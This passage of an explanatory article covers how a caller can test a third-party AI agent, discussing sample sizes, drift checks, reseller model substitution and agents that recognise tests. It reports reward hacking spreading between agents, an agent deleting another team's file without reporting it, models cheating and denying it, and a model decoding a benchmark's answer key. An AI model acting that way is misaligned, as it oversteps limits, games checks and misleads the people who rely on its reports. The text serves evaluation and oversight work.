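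Requiring a perfect record also rejects good agents. Mittal's strong agent is accurate enough for the job in the first row, but it would get all 29 probes right only about 9% of the time. To accept such agents, a planner has to allow some failures and use a larger sample to reach the same confidence.

### Why 300 trials may count as fewer

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the planner runs 30 contracts ten times each. If the agent always misreads the same clause in the same way, the nine extra runs of that contract add nothing. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

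n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of runs per contract and r is the correlation between runs of the same contract. With r at 0.5, the 300 trials are worth about 55, and a clean record supports only "under about 5.5%". With r at 1 they are worth 30, and the limit is 10%. Repeated runs do show whether an agent fails on a given contract every time or only sometimes, but new contracts do more to narrow the limit.

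The rule also covers only the kind of situation that the planner sampled, and behaviour can change sharply with the surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

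Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The habit also carried over to a fresh problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If Harrow's agent hands cross-references to other agents and reads their work, clean results from solo probes are weak evidence of how it will behave in that team.

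### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker

Running hundreds of probes is impractical for most callers, but one tester can run them and publish the results for everyone. The AI security company Gray Swan does this for leading models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker lists 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private.

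Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

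| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A caller could not have learned this from any agent card. Knowing the developer doesn't help much either, because two of Google's models differ by a factor of nearly eight. The caller needs to know the exact model.

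Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The same average can also come from very different patterns of cheating. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The difference matters to the planner, and the results Gray Swan publishes for each environment could help tell the two apart.

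A model that scores low on this benchmark may still do well on others. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. That result may matter more for an agent that reads contracts drafted by other companies' lawyers. The scores also come from Gray Swan's set-up, and Harrow's instructions could raise or lower them, as Kouremetis's did.

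Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so questioning alone would probably not have shown how many cheated.

### Rechecking over time

A test result describes the agent on the day of the test. The agent's behaviour may later change while its declaration stays the same. A caller can detect this drift by continuing to send probes.

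Suppose the planner uses Harrow's agent all year and sends it 20 new typed contracts a week as probes, with an alarm at three or more errors. While the agent is right 97% of the time, there will be a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If Harrow switches to a cheaper model that is right 55% of the time, the first batch will almost certainly set off the alarm. If accuracy falls only to 90%, each batch has a 32% chance of setting it off, so the planner will need about three weeks on average to notice.

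The contracts have to be new each time, or at least unpublished, because an operator could store the correct answers to probes it had seen before. At £20 per reference summary, the scheme costs £400 a week. A planner with less at stake could send fewer probes and accept that small declines would go unnoticed for longer.

### Whether a provider serves the model it names

Harrow might not know that its model has changed. Operators often buy access to models from resellers called relays, which pass requests on to the developer. A relay could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the expensive one.

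Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. Their main test, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

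In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain 11 flagged endpoints. But Zhang and colleagues chose the three resellers for their popularity and range of models, and do not extend the figure to the other 14 resellers. Official services and well-documented resellers may behave much better.

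The problem has outlasted the models in that study. *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026) tested relays' answers, handling of tool permissions and billed usage. It covered 36 combinations of relay and model, and retested 35 of them 11 to 18 days later. Six relays had problems in both rounds, but 7 of the 35 combinations gained or lost a flag for a problem between rounds, so a single test can miss a problem or catch one that soon disappears. Five relays also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more units of input text than the official service did for identical requests.

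These tests are difficult because honest providers can run the same model differently. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists some differences between companies that host the same open model, including how far they compress it, how much text it can take in and which safety filters surround it. According to *CertClaim* (2026), earlier tests compare a service with the claimed model in one reference set-up, so an honest provider that changes its settings appears to be cheating.

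*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate honest changes from substitution by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let sₜ be the surprise of token t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. Let Hₜ be the surprise expected at that point and σₜ² its variance. The score of a reply is

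z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

If a reply's expected total surprise is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and its actual total is 58, its z-score is 3.6. Honest settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces some replies with very high scores. The auditor adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores centre on zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The service fails if there are more of these than the real model would produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

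The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints. When a provider swapped the model in 10% of requests, the test needed only 200 requests to catch the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never caught the swap in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model on the developer's own platform. After the researchers adjusted two older tests to tolerate the same variation in honest endpoints, those tests caught none of the 10% substitutions they were given.

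An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model, which rules out closed models such as GPT and Claude. At the highest false-alarm rate, an honest provider audited monthly would also have about a 58% chance of being falsely accused at least once within a year, so a single failure should lead to a second test before anyone cancels a contract.

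An agent's text depends heavily on its operator's instructions, so *AgentProv* (2026) tests its actions instead. It has the model choose tools in a set of prepared situations and compares the pattern of choices with that of the model it is claimed to be. In tests on 630 pairs of models, it detected every substitution of one model for the other. *CertClaim* objects that new instructions may also change which tools the model chooses.

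Even a perfect identity test would not tell the planner how well an agent will do its work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all three endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model on LLMmap, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. They also trailed it by more than 40 percentage points on a test of legal reasoning. The study could not establish why. A different model can also perform about as well as the advertised one on some tasks. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini resembled a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scores within two points of GPT-4o-mini on a science test but far below it on competition mathematics. A caller that sent only science questions would not have noticed the difference. The planner therefore learns most from probes that resemble its hardest contracts, whatever model is behind the agent.

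### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the results then show only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. More probes won't fix this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the reasons outside tests of a finished model are not enough.

Models can identify the specific test they are taking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's March finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require web research. In those runs it found the answers online and decoded them, so its score measured its skill at finding the answer key.

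An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can make its safety results better or worse. It might behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or take less care because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic at first blamed its models' break-ins on a belief that everything was a simulation, but later withdrew that explanation.

A clean record is weaker evidence if the agent recognised some of the tests. Suppose it recognises half of the planner's 300 probes and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 150 are informative, and they support "under 2%" instead of "under 1%". If it recognises all 300, the probes provide no evidence of how it behaves unobserved. The planner doesn't know what share the agent recognised, and asking the agent would only produce another self-report.

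The usual reply is to make tests more realistic. This is hard for a laboratory testing whether a model would blackmail somebody, because it has to invent a whole company and its emails. Invented scenarios can also lose the feature that caused the misbehaviour, as many did in Blandfort and Pawar's study. The planner's task is easier because it can take real contracts that a lawyer has already summarised and send them through the same account, with the same instructions, mixed in with ordinary jobs. The agent then has very little evidence that it is being tested. This works less well for rare events, since a contract that invites serious misconduct will usually look odd.

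Sampling from real use goes further, because the agent has no test to recognise. The planner lets the agent summarise all 400 contracts. Before anyone relies on the summaries, the planner picks 60 at random and has a lawyer compare them with the originals. If all 60 are right, the planner can be 95% confident that no more than about 18 of the 400 are wrong. The sample also comes from the actual mix of typed and scanned contracts. But by then the agent has received every confidential document, so the planner can't use this method to decide whether to trust Harrow with them.

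Apollo Research proposes that developers give outside testers the same access as their own employees, so that the testers can follow a model through development. It argues that tests of the finished version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo is working towards becoming such a tester, so it has an interest in the proposal, but its point about timing holds regardless. A planner that reaches Harrow's agent over the internet will never have such access and has to rely on realistic probes and samples of finished work.

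### What testing costs, and where asking still helps

Machine time is a small part of the cost of testing, so testing is cheap unless a person has to check the answers. The 200 replies in an *API-TAIL* audit cost less than a tenth of a cent each, whereas a lawyer's reference summary costs £20 in the planner's case.

| Source of evidence | Cost to the planner | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Less than a penny | Ideas about what to test |
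| One probe | £20 | A rise from 50% to 63% that the agent is strong |
| 29 clean probes | £580 | A failure rate under 10% |
| Shared evaluation with 3,000 clean probes, split between 1,000 callers | £60 | A failure rate under 0.1% on the evaluation's own tasks |

The shared evaluation is by far the best value, and Mittal likewise calls it wasteful for every caller to repeat the same tests. Its weakness is that the shared contracts may be unlike the planner's, and an operator can tune its agent to a test that everybody uses. The planner can check for this by running a few tests of its own. If the shared evaluation scores the agent at 97% and the planner finds four errors in 20 of its own contracts, the chance of four or more errors would be only about 0.3% if the 97% figure held for those contracts. Mittal suggests that callers keep such comparisons and discount any evaluator whose figures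 are regularly too high.

Asking can make the planner's few probes more productive. If it can afford 20 probes, it can first follow Blandfort and Pawar's advice and ask several models about AI agents in general, for example which kinds of contract such agents tend to summarise badly. If the replies mention scans, cross-references and clauses with double negatives, the planner can send the agent a few contracts of each kind instead of 20 ordinary ones. If the suggestion about double negatives is wrong, the planner wastes a few probes but doesn't end up trusting a bad agent because of it.

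Harrow's declarations can guide the tests in the same way. If its card lists trouble with scans, the planner knows to test them, or can send them elsewhere without testing at all. If the card instead claims 97% accuracy "including scanned contracts", the planner can check that specific claim, and five scans would be enough to show that it is false. The planner shouldn't drop a probe because the agent denies a weakness, since many of the denials in Blandfort and Pawar's study were false.
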